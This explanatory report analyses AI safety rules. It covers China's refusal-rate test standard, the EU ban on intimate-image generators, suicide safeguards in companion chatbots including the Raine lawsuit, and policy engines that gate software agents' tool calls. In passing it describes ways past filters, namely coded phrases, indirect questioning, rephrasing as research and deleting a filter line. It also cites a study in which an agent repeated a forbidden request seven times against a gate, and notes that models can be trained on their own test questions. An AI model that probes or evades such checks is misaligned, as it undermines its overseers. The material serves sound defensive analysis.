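GB/T 45654 is a "recommended" standard and is not binding by itself, though Bit Wise expected it to become binding in practice. The 90% pass rate is in its main text, while the refusal rates and list sizes are in an appendix marked "for Reference".

### The figures

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The minimum numbers of keywords and test questions depend on the group:

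| Group | Risks | Example | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting separatism, promoting terrorism | 200 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Discrimination by gender or age | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Disclosing trade secrets | None | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation | None | 20 |
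| Unsuitability for sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate medical information | None | 20 |

These minimums add up to 2,500 keywords and 1,130 questions. The required totals are much higher, and the provider decides which risks the rest should cover:

| Item | Minimum size | Result required | Update at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 10,000 | None | Weekly |
| Questions that may produce unsafe content | 2,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks | Monthly |
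| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | It refuses at least 95% | Monthly |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | It refuses at most 5% | Monthly |

The last two rows limit both how often a model answers forbidden questions and how often it refuses permitted ones. A model that refused everything would score 100% on the forbidden questions but fail on the permitted ones. The permitted questions must cover China's political system, history and ethnic groups, among other subjects, so a provider can't pass by refusing to discuss politics.

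### How a provider builds to the figures

Before collecting training data from a website or other source, the provider checks a random sample. It must reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", a term that covers 29 of the 31 risks. It samples the data again after collection and then filters all of it, using keywords, trained classifiers and manual checks. In the assessment, people examine at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be clean. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of what it checks must be clean.

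Bit Wise reports that several Chinese lawyers considered the rules on tracing the origin of training data hard to enforce, and that Alibaba asked for looser limits on data in return for more restrictions on outputs.

The provider then trains the model to refuse forbidden questions, using examples that staff have labelled. A second person must approve every safety label. This training largely determines whether the model passes the 90% test, because the standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct, unprocessed output. If 85% of a model's raw answers pass, the provider has to change the model to reach 90%, because an output filter does not alter the raw answers.

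The provider must check what users type, with keywords, classifiers or other means, and announce a rule for suspending people who repeatedly enter forbidden content. The standard doesn't specify how many attempts should trigger a suspension. If the model runs on the user's own device, the software must also check outputs, keep safety logs and regularly update its keyword list when the device is online.

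Online services seem to check outputs too. A reader commenting on Bit Wise's article describes DeepSeek's chatbot starting to answer a sensitive question and then deleting the whole answer. This suggests that a separate filter was checking the model's output.

For the assessment, the provider draws at least 1,000 questions from the bank of 2,000 for people to mark and at least 1,000 for software to mark. Both results must reach 90%. The provider also draws at least 300 questions from each of the two refusal banks. Providers may hire an outside agency to run the tests, but people in the industry told Bit Wise that almost all providers run them themselves. Providers must repeat the assessment after "important" updates, but the standard does not define "important".

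NetEase, a Chinese company that sells compliance services, says that provincial regulators often expect more than the standard requires. Bit Wise cites NetEase's advice to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 test questions and to show a refusal rate of at least 97%.

### Keywords and classifiers

A keyword filter searches a message for the terms on its list and acts if it finds one. It is fast, and the log can record which term triggered it. If the authorities announce a new forbidden topic, the provider can add the relevant words within minutes.

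But the filter ignores context, so if "bomb" is on the list, it will block a question about bath bombs. Chinese text causes extra false positives because it has no spaces between words. For example, the Chinese for "24-port switch", a piece of network equipment, contains two neighbouring characters that together mean "oral sex".

Users also learn to avoid the listed words. Some people in China have written "35 May" to mean 4 June, the date of the 1989 crackdown on the Tiananmen Square protests. A filter that lists only "4 June" will miss this until someone adds the new phrase, and weekly updates shorten that delay but can't prevent it.

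A classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to sort messages into categories. Because it uses the whole message, it can recognise a request for bomb-making instructions that never uses the word "bomb", and it will probably allow a message about bath bombs. It works less well on expressions unlike its training examples. It also needs new examples before it can reliably recognise a new topic, and an engineer may struggle to explain why it blocked a particular message.

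Providers therefore have good reason to use both keyword lists and classifiers. The standard requires the keyword list to cover only the 17 risks in the first two groups, while the classifiers have to cover all 31. This makes sense because some of the other risks, such as defamation, have no typical vocabulary. Defamation depends on whether a statement about someone is true, which a classifier often can't determine either.

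### How often a substandard model passes

A test on 1,000 questions only estimates how a model behaves. Suppose 89% of its answers would pass if the provider could test every question that users might ask. On average, 890 answers out of 1,000 would pass, with a standard deviation of:

√(1,000 × 0.89 × 0.11) ≈ 9.9

The model needs 900, about one standard deviation above its average, and it will get there by luck about 17% of the time. The same calculation for other models gives:

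| True pass rate | Chance of at least 900 passes in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 88% | 3% |
| 89% | 17% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 91% | 88% |
| 92% | 99% |

A model that only just meets the requirement fails the test almost half the time, so a careful provider will aim for 92% or more. With 10,000 questions, a model at 89% would pass less than once in 1,000 tests.

If the standard's second test, which is marked by software, uses different questions from the first, the chance of a lucky pass falls from 17% to about 3% (0.17 × 0.17), assuming that the software marks answers as people would. But the standard does not require different questions or limit the number of attempts. A provider that used the same questions for both tests and drew a new random set for each attempt would have a 43% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

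Chance affects the refusal tests more because they can use as few as 300 questions. A model with a true refusal rate of 94% on forbidden questions would reach the required 95% about 28% of the time.

The provider writes the test questions, but all of these figures are calculated as if the questions were a random sample of what users might ask. If 89% is the model's pass rate on the provider's own bank of 2,000 questions, the test covers half the bank, and the chance of passing by luck falls from 17% to about 9%. A provider could also write easy questions, which would affect the result far more than sampling error.

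### Passing the test and behaving well

The argument for numerical rules is that everyone can tell whether a provider has met them. Engineers don't have to invent a measure, as they do for the EU's duty of effective oversight, and they know from the start that 899 passes out of 1,000 are too few. The authorities can also ask the same questions and compare the results.

However, someone still has to decide whether each answer passes. The standard tells providers to write their own criteria for recognising the 31 risks, including "harming the national image". Suppose a strict marker fails 120 of 1,000 answers and a lenient marker fails 90. The model scores 88% with the first marker and 91% with the second. The regulators' own tests should discourage lenient marking, but they also encourage providers to block too much, since a provider can't be sure which answers the regulator will fail.

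An average can also hide a serious weakness. The bank needs only 50 questions on terrorism and extremism, so a random sample of 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 might include 25 of them. A model could fail all 25 and lose only 2.5 percentage points. The bank must also cover every language the service supports, but there is no separate pass rate for each language. A model that passes 93% of 900 questions in Chinese and 70% of 100 in English scores 90.7% overall.

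The standard also allows providers to train a model on the questions used to test it. It suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, and it does not require the final test to use questions the model has never seen. A model can learn to refuse those particular questions without learning to refuse similar ones.

The test also does not require anyone to try to get around a refusal. Bit Wise notes that a model could pass even if it gave in when a user rephrased a forbidden question as academic research. It adds that commercial Chinese models resist such simple tricks in practice, and that services usually close the chat after a refusal. However, the reader who saw DeepSeek delete an answer found that it refused some direct questions but answered them in detail when approached indirectly, though this is only one person's account. The standard does not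 require providers to publish their scores, which makes it harder for outsiders to check either claim.

The political objection is more serious. Bit Wise calls political censorship the standard's "bottom line", and the keyword requirements support this. The standard requires twice as many keywords per risk for the group that includes subversion and separatism as for discrimination, and none for defamation or privacy. The limit on refusing permitted questions offers little protection because it doesn't measure honesty, so a chatbot that gives only the government's account of a historical event still counts as having answered.

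Numerical requirements make a rule easier to enforce, whether the rule is good or bad. A model that passes 99% of this test may be safer for someone asking about explosives, but it also censors more effectively. Other countries could copy the method without the list of forbidden content. The pair of refusal tests is especially worth copying, because a rule that measures only harmful answers rewards providers for refusing too much.

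### The EU ban on intimate-image generators

By contrast, the EU's ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent contains no numerical requirements. It has applied since 2 December 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the ban was not in the Commission's proposal, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, introduced it in March 2026.

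Under the European Union's final text, a provider may not put a system on the market if its intended purpose is to generate such material. A general image generator is also illegal if it meets both of these conditions:

- Its design or abilities make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification.
- It lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to "reliably prevent" that outcome and to correct misuse that the provider observes or that others report.

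A deployer breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of creating such material, so an accidental image does not count.

The recitals list possible safeguards, including data cleaning, refusal training, content filters and abuse detection, which resemble the stages in the Chinese standard. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. A filter that is adequate today may therefore become inadequate when better ones appear.

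The engineer has to decide what counts as a sufficient reduction and how to demonstrate it. Suppose testers make 3,000 varied attempts to produce a forbidden image and the filter blocks them all. When a filter has no failures in n attempts, its true failure rate is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence), which here is 0.1%. If users make 10,000 similar attempts a day, up to ten might still succeed. The regulation doesn't specify whether that is acceptable. A 90% threshold like China's would allow 1,000, which shows that a threshold taken from a different problem can fit badly.

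Some legal conditions are also hard for software to check. The ban on intimate images covers realistic depictions of an identifiable person who has not given explicit consent, but a filter can't determine from a photo whether the person consented. The simplest guardrail would reject every request to undress someone in an uploaded photo. This would block some lawful uses, such as a medical simulation the patient has agreed to, but the provider of a general image generator will probably accept those false positives. A provider whose product is intended for consensual intimate images needs a reliable way to collect and prove consent.

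Testing can itself be illegal, because generating child sexual abuse material is generally a crime even when the purpose is to test a filter. The recitals allow such tests where national law provides a defence, so a provider should check for one before testing starts. A test that stops before the model produces an image is safer but can't show whether the output filter works.

When anyone can download a model, a user may be able to switch off its filter by deleting one line of code, and the regulation doesn't settle whether this is a "significant technical modification". If it isn't, the provider has to build the protection into the model itself, for example by removing nude images from the training data.

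Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, points out that the Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices do not cover the new bans. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for these bans until 8 January 2027. Providers can already be fined up to €35 million or 7% of annual turnover, according to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026). Until the guidelines are final, a provider's best protection is probably a written record of which attacks it tested, how many succeeded and why it considered the remaining risk acceptable.

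## Suicide and self-harm safeguards in chatbots

Laws in California, New York and China now require companies to respond when users of companion chatbots talk about suicide or self-harm. A companion chatbot, such as a virtual friend, holds personal conversations that can continue from one day to the next. Each company decides how its software recognises someone at risk and what the software does next. The laws set no error rates, unlike China's standard for generative AI.

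### What the three laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, prohibits operators from offering a companion chatbot unless they have a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". When a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the protocol must at least refer them to a crisis service such as a hotline. The operator must also publish details of the protocol.

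This wording is hard to turn into a specification. Suicidal ideation means thoughts of suicide, which a user may have but a chatbot can't literally produce. On a broad reading, "self-harm content" could include a summary of *Romeo and Juliet*. A workable requirement would bar the chatbot from ever encouraging self-harm or explaining how to do it, but allow it to discuss the subject in fiction, in history and when users talk about their own feelings.

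New York's law, in the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), is more explicit about detection. It requires a protocol that includes "reasonable efforts for detecting and addressing" users' expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* notes that the law does not define "expression" or specify what is "reasonable" beyond the crisis referral.

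China's interim measures on human-like AI services go beyond referral and include a duty to contact someone who knows the user, according to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the final text. The dates and penalties in the table also draw on the National Law Review, Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

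| | California | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 | 15 July 2026 |
| Trigger | The user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | The same | The user is clearly in an extreme situation that threatens life or health |
| Minimum response | Crisis referral | Crisis referral | Intervene, and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact |
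| Enforcement | People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | Fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if a violation harms someone's life or health |

A Chinese draft from December 2025 would have required a person to take over the conversation when a user expressed suicidal intent, according to Rahmat Lim's *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*. The final measures leave out this duty. Providers can still choose human takeover as their way of intervening, but they do not have to keep staff available at all hours to do it. They must ask users for their age and the details of a guardian or emergency contact at registration.

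The laws set numerical requirements only for secondary matters such as break reminders. SB 243 requires a reminder at least every three hours for users the operator knows are minors, and China requires one every two hours for all users. An engineer can test this by timing the reminders on a test account, but first needs to decide whether a ten-minute pause restarts the count.

It is less clear whether these laws cover a general chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. SB 243 applies to systems that are "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several interactions, which seems to fit ChatGPT. The law exempts bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service. China's measures exempt question-answering services and work assistants only if these involve no continuing emotional interaction.

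### From a message to a response

A safeguard of this kind usually works as a series of stages, and the company has a decision to make at each one:

| Stage | What happens | Decision for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Message check | A classifier scores each message for signs of risk | Which examples to train it on |
| Conversation check | A slower model reads the whole chat, and perhaps notes from earlier chats | How far back to look |
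| Threshold | The software compares the score with a cut-off | How many false alarms to accept |
| Changed reply | The chatbot refuses dangerous details, responds with care and shows a crisis service | Whether to continue the chat or end it |
| Human review | A trained person reads the flagged chat | How quickly, and how much of it |
| Notice | A parent or chosen contact receives a message | What to reveal |
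| Log | The system records the time, score, model version and response | How long to keep the record, and who can see it |

ChatGPT has most of these stages. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some conversations that showed signs of acute distress to slower reasoning models, which it said apply safety guidelines more consistently (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive alerts.

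Adults can now choose someone to receive a similar alert, as OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains. If automated monitoring detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then reads the case, ideally within an hour, and decides whether to send a notice. The notice gives only the general reason and includes none of the chat. An hour may be too long in an emergency, so the chatbot's immediate reply still matters most.

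### Single messages and whole conversations

A classifier that scores only the latest message can miss risk that builds up slowly. For example, a user might write on Monday that nobody would miss him, and on Thursday ask for help finding a new home for his dog. The request is ordinary on its own, but it may be a warning sign when read with Monday's message.

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards could break down in long conversations, and that its classifier sometimes underestimated how serious content was and so let it through.

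*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes OpenAI's later solution, which has two parts. OpenAI trained the model to use warning signs from earlier in the same chat. For risk that spreads over several chats, a separate model writes short "safety summaries", which ChatGPT uses only when they are relevant to a serious concern. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time.

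Reading every conversation in full after every message would be slow and expensive. A company can instead run the full check when one message scores highly, at regular intervals such as every 20 messages, and when several mildly worrying messages arrive within a week. If only a high score triggered the check, it would never run for the man with the dog.

### Why most alarms are false

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users, or 150,000 in every 100 million, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Because this share is so small, even an accurate detector will mostly flag people who are not at risk.

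Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations and 0.15% of them, or 1,500, involve someone at risk. (OpenAI's figure counts users, so applying it to conversations is a simplification.) The detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- true flags: 1,500 × 0.95 = 1,425
- false flags: 998,500 × 0.01 = 9,985
- share of flags that are right: 1,425 / (1,425 + 9,985) ≈ 12.5%

About one flag in eight is correct, and the detector misses 75 people. Catching everyone would add only 75 true flags, whereas halving the false alarm rate would remove almost 5,000 false ones. Engineers who want fewer wasted reviews should therefore focus on reducing false alarms.

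Flagging single messages accurately is even harder, because OpenAI found explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in only 0.05% of them. With the same detector, about one in 22 flagged messages would actually contain such signs.

The next table shows the effect of moving the threshold. The middle row repeats the example, and the other two use invented rates:

| Threshold | At-risk conversations caught | False alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Missed | Flags that are right |
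|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 1,485 | 49,925 | 15 | 1 in 35 |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 1,425 | 9,985 | 75 | 1 in 8 |
| High | 80% | 0.2% | 1,200 | 1,997 | 300 | 3 in 8 |

A company can set different thresholds for different responses. Showing a hotline number barely inconveniences a user who doesn't need it, so the low threshold may be right for that. Messaging a user's mother is much more intrusive and needs stronger evidence. The three laws leave these choices to the operator, although a court might later decide that a threshold was too high to be "reasonable".

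### Human reviewers and privacy

Reviewing the 11,410 flags in the middle row would take 951 hours at five minutes each. If the million conversations were one day's traffic, the company would need about 127 reviewers working seven and a half hours each, and more to review overnight flags within an hour. With too few reviewers, the reviews would be rushed, as they were when doctors signed insurance denials in batches.

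A second model can shorten the queue by reading each flagged conversation in full and filtering out most of the false flags. If it passes on 95% of the true flags and 10% of the false ones, reviewers receive about 2,350 cases, more than half of them true flags, and need 196 hours to review them. But the system then misses 146 people instead of 75, because the second model rejects some true flags. The company can limit the harm by showing the crisis referral after the first flag and using the second model only to decide which conversations reviewers see.

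Each false flag that reaches a reviewer also exposes someone's private conversation to a stranger. In the middle row, reviewers would read 9,985 conversations by people who were not at risk, including some who were grieving or writing a novel. If users learn that this happens often, some may stop confiding in the chatbot, including people who need help. Reviewers should therefore see only as much of a chat as they need to make a decision, with the user's name replaced by a code.

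Notifying a family can cause harm even when the alert is correct, for example if a violent parent is the cause of the teenager's distress. OpenAI leaves chat details out of its alerts, which reduces this risk but does not remove it. China's duty to contact the guardian or emergency contact is harder to adapt to such a case. If a provider met that duty by sending automatic notices based on the detector in the example, it would wrongly alert seven families for every one it alerted correctly.

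### What OpenAI and others have measured

OpenAI has tested how often ChatGPT gives the intended response to conversations about suicide and self-harm:

| Date and test | Result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025: more than 1,000 difficult conversations, scored by software | 91% compliant, up from 77% for the GPT-5 version of August 2025 | An outside definition of compliance |
| October 2025: clinicians' ratings of 630 responses | 52% fewer undesired answers than the older GPT-4o | The rate for each model |
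| October 2025: long, difficult conversations | More than 95% reliable | Whether this counts replies or whole conversations |
| May 2026: long single conversations | 50% improvement in safe responses | The starting rate |
| May 2026: risk spread over several conversations | 39% improvement in safe responses | The starting rate |

OpenAI chose test cases that its models were likely to get wrong, so the 91% does not mean that ChatGPT mishandles 9% of ordinary conversations about suicide. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that error rates in such tests are not typical of normal use. For real traffic, OpenAI estimates only a relative change, a 65% fall in responses that do not fully comply.

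The 91% score also depends on what counts as a good response. Clinicians who rated the answers agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. The software that produced the score checks answers against OpenAI's own guidelines, so the score measures how closely the model follows them. Some clinicians would probably reject answers that passed.

The 95% result for long conversations is much weaker if it is the rate for each reply rather than for whole conversations. At 95% per reply, and if errors are independent, the chance that 20 risky replies in a row are all compliant is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The May 2026 improvements are also hard to interpret without a baseline, since a 50% gain could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

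OpenAI also ran more than 4,000 checks on the safety summaries, which scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a summary matters more than one in a single reply because it can make the chatbot treat a user as suicidal in later, unrelated chats.

In August 2025, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published an independent comparison of how ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude responded to 30 questions about suicide, ranked by risk. Fortune (2025) reports that the chatbots generally avoided answering the most dangerous questions but were inconsistent on less extreme ones whose answers could still harm someone. A risk threshold for refusing to answer can produce this pattern, since small differences in wording matter most for questions near the cut-off. The researchers asked separate questions, which don't test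 the long conversations in which OpenAI had found its safeguards weakest. All three companies have also released new models since the study.

### Raine v. OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI on the day that study appeared. Their son, a 16-year-old from California, had died by suicide earlier in 2025. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* includes claims for defective design, failure to warn and negligence. The parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son and gave him harmful information over several months.

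Much of the case concerns what OpenAI's software had already detected. The complaint states that the moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%, according to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's ChatGPT assisted death*. It alleges that no safety protocol then ended the conversations or directed him to human help. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* also quotes the complaint's count of 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT, six times as many as Adam made.

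The complaint also alleges that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). An amended version alleges that the company relaxed its self-harm safeguards in the months before Adam's death (Ostrovsky, 2025).

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its November 2025 reply, it said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). According to OpenAI, Adam also told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted (MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025)). OpenAI also blamed "misuse",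 because its terms forbid teenagers to use ChatGPT without a parent's permission and forbid anyone to discuss suicide with it (IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine*).

If the complaint's figures are right, the classifier detected the risk. A 90% threshold would have flagged 23 messages and a 50% threshold 181, so almost any threshold should have led to a response. The alleged failure resembles Knight Capital's $2 million position limit, which was not connected to anything that could block an order. A simple rule, such as human review after three flags above 50% in a week, would have connected the classifier to a response.

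Both sides' accounts could be partly true, since a chatbot can recommend a hotline many times and still continue a harmful conversation. Under a law that required only referrals, OpenAI could cite those 100 messages to prove compliance. SB 243, which took effect after Adam's death, also requires a protocol against harmful content. The argument about terms of use would be weak under SB 243 or New York's law, because both were written on the assumption that some users will talk about suicide.

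The case is still at an early stage. In January 2026, a California judge grouped it with about a dozen similar lawsuits and paused them until a trial judge was in place (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August the trial judge appointed lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Tech Justice Law, which also represents the Raines, filed three more suits in October (Tech Justice Law, 2026).

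### Estimating a user's age

The Los Angeles Times (2025) reports that the Raines want the court to order mandatory age verification and parental controls. SB 243 requires less. Its extra protections apply only to users the operator "knows" are minors, so a company that never asks about age may have fewer duties than one that does. China closes this gap by requiring providers to take effective measures to identify minors. Providers must switch minors to a special mode, may not offer them a virtual partner or relative, and must give users a way to complain if the provider gets their age wrong.

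Software can estimate age from what people write and when they are online, but it will make many mistakes. Suppose 10% of a million users are minors, and an estimator correctly identifies 90% of minors and 90% of adults. It would put 90,000 minors and 90,000 adults in the mode for minors, and treat 10,000 minors as adults. Many of these mistakes would probably involve people close to 18.

Checking identity documents would be more accurate, but every adult would have to show one before discussing private matters, and a data breach could link names to conversations about suicide. A company could instead ask for a document only from adults who want to leave the special mode. In this example, up to 90,000 people would have to show a document instead of 900,000, although the 10,000 minors would still go unnoticed.

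### Refusing too much

The Raines also want ChatGPT to end a conversation automatically when a user discusses methods of suicide or self-harm. This would reliably stop the chatbot from providing dangerous details, but it would also cut off a person in crisis and perhaps send them to a less careful chatbot. OpenAI instead trains ChatGPT to refuse the details, continue talking and direct the user to help. This approach seems better for a first warning sign, but only if ChatGPT keeps refusing throughout a long conversation, and the Raines dispute that it does.

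Too much caution can also hurt people who are not in danger. A woman who has lost her brother to suicide may want to talk about him, and a chatbot that answers every message with a hotline number is little help to her. OpenAI tested for this in May 2026 and found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without safety summaries. But everyday chats are a lenient test because most never come near the threshold. A stricter test would use conversations that mention suicide harmlessly, such as those of bereaved relatives, student nurses and novelists, and set a maximum refusal rate for them, as the Chinese standard does for permitted questions.

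### Whether crisis referrals help

California and New York both rely on crisis referrals, but neither requires operators to find out whether people use them. From July 2027, California's SB 243 will require operators to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals they made in the previous year and to describe their protocols. The office will publish data from the reports.

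The number of referrals will be almost impossible to interpret. In the threshold table, the same users would produce 51,410 referrals at the low setting and 3,197 at the high setting. A high count could mean that many users are in distress, that the detector is too sensitive, or that one person received the same message 100 times. SB 243 requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts but does not specify any.

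An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to disclose more. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, they would have had to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often a chatbot raised the subject itself, and to submit to regular independent audits. The count of times a chatbot raised the subject would have covered one of the Raines' main allegations. According to a later legislative analysis, lawmakers replaced the audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some of its supporters.

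OpenAI bases Trusted Contact on expert guidance that social connection helps protect people against suicide. This is a good reason to expect the feature to help, but a notice that arrives late or goes to the wrong person might not help. A company could learn more, without withholding help from anyone, by comparing two kinds of referral, such as a phone number in the text and a button that starts a call. If 4% of people used the phone number and 6% used the button, the company would need about 1,900 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. Using a referral does not prove that someone became safer, so the company would also need follow-up data from the crisis service, with the user's consent.

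## Approval prompts, permission rules and run records for software agents

A software agent carries out tasks by calling tools, for example to search a database, run code or send an email, sometimes over thousands of steps. Like a chatbot, it can harm someone through what it writes, but it can also do harm through these actions. A company that runs an agent needs guardrails to block harmful actions, people who can intervene, and a record of what the agent did.

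### Which legal duties reach an agent

The AI Act's high-risk duties depend on how a system is used, so they cover only some agents. An agent that reads CVs and rejects applicants would be high-risk, but the same agent would not be if it booked business trips. The duties will often not cover coding agents, which write and change software. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, point out that the logging and oversight duties apply to a high-risk system in operation, and not automatically to a tool that helped to build it. If an engineer uses a coding agent to write CV-sorting software, the software is high-risk but the agent probably isn't.

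Other laws also apply to agents indirectly. An agent that rejects applicants with no person involved makes an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, and a broker's order limits apply to an agent that trades. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to list the components in their software, but it does not require a log of the agent session that added them.

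The AI Act's articles on logging and oversight arguably suit systems that produce a single output. Article 14 requires that a person be able to interpret "the output" and override it, which makes sense for a score given to a CV. If an agent takes 200 steps, it is unclear which of them is the output. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes a related problem, which is that a reviewer who checks each step separately will miss harm that comes from a combination of steps. Reading a customer database may be harmless, and so may emailing another company, but an agent that does one and then the other may have leaked data.

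The duties apply to a system's use, however many steps it takes. Article 14 requires oversight "during the period in which they are in use", and Article 12 requires a system to be able to record events over its whole lifetime. The duties therefore apply to a hiring agent, but this leaves open what a person should oversee. The provider can ask someone to approve each step, the plan, or only the steps that look dangerous given what came before, and these choices lead to very different software.

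### Rules held outside the model

The easiest guardrail to add is a sentence in the agent's instructions, such as "never email customer data without approval". This makes a violation less likely but cannot prevent one. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compares written rules with an enforced gate outside the agent, using four coding agents. With neutral instructions and no gate, agents crossed a forbidden boundary in 4 of 60 runs. Where there was a gate, it refused requests in 5 of 90 steps, all from the same agent. In one of those steps, the agent made a forbidden request seven times and then reported the refusals in its final message. The numbers are small, and the study's pre-set tests were inconclusive. The results suggest that agents mostly stay within the rules, and that a gate matters in the few cases where they don't.

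Ordinary access control is also enforced, but it does not take into account what an agent has already done. An agent with permission to read a database and to send email can therefore leak the database. Kaptein and colleagues propose a policy engine, a separate program that checks each tool call before it runs. Each rule in the engine computes a score between 0 and 1 from the agent's identity, its actions so far, the proposed call and the actions of the company's other agents. Depending on the scores, the engine allows the call, refuses it or refers it to a person.

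One of Kaptein and colleagues' rules restricts what an agent may send outside the company after reading sensitive data. It scores each external call by dividing the highest sensitivity level the agent has read so far by the top level of the scale. Internal calls score 0. The next table applies this rule to a hiring agent, using an invented scale from 0 (public) to 4 (medical). The company asks a person about calls that score at least 0.5 but less than 0.9, and refuses calls that score 0.9 or more.

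| Step | Proposed tool call | Highest sensitivity read before it | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the job advert (level 0) | 0 | 0 | Allow |
| 2 | Search the web for typical salaries | 0 | 0 | Allow |
| 3 | Read 30 CVs (level 3) | 0 | 0 | Allow |
| 4 | Email a summary to the hiring manager | 3 | 0 | Allow |
| 5 | Search the web for an applicant's last employer | 3 | 0.75 | Ask a person |
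| 6 | Read a medical questionnaire (level 4) | 3 | 0 | Allow |
| 7 | Email an outside recruiter | 4 | 1 | Refuse |

Access control would treat steps 2 and 5 alike because both are web searches. The policy engine treats them differently because the agent read the CVs in between, and a search query can carry personal data out of the company. The engine keeps a few values for each task, such as the highest sensitivity so far, the number of steps and whether a person has given approval. It updates them after every step so that it does not have to reread the whole history.

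An engineer can test the rule by proposing the same external call before and after the agent reads a labelled file. A second test should involve two agents, with the hiring manager's own agent reading the summary from step 4 and forwarding it to a recruiter. That agent has never opened a CV, so its history shows no labelled files, and the engine can catch the problem only if the summary carries the sensitivity label too.

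### What a policy engine costs and misses

The rule depends on labels, so a CV saved in an unlabelled folder counts as public. It also treats harmless searches and leaks alike, so after step 3 a person has to approve every web search, even one for the spelling of a street name. Kaptein and colleagues recommend finding such problems early by running a new rule in a mode that only logs its decisions, and checking these against real runs before letting the engine block anything.

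Rules can also interfere with each other. The engine combines the scores of all the rules into one:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁) × (1 − π₂) × … × (1 − πₙ)

Here π₁ to πₙ are the scores of the individual rules. Ten rules that each give a score of 0.1 combine to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, so the engine might stop a call even though each score is low. Kaptein and colleagues describe v as the probability that the call violates at least one rule. That is correct only if the rules err independently and each score is a true probability. Neither is likely, because the same file may trigger several rules, and the scores in the paper's example engine only indicate severity. A company that wants predictable decisions would do better to use yes-or-no rules, which Kaptein and colleagues expect to be the large majority of rules in practice.

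Every call has to pass through the engine, so the company must decide what happens when the engine fails. If agents carry on, they run without the guardrail and nobody notices. If they stop, a fault in one program halts all of them. According to the paper, stopping is the only acceptable default where the law requires the guardrail. A company that rents an agent from another firm may have no way to intercept its calls. It can then only detect violations afterwards in the logs, not prevent them.

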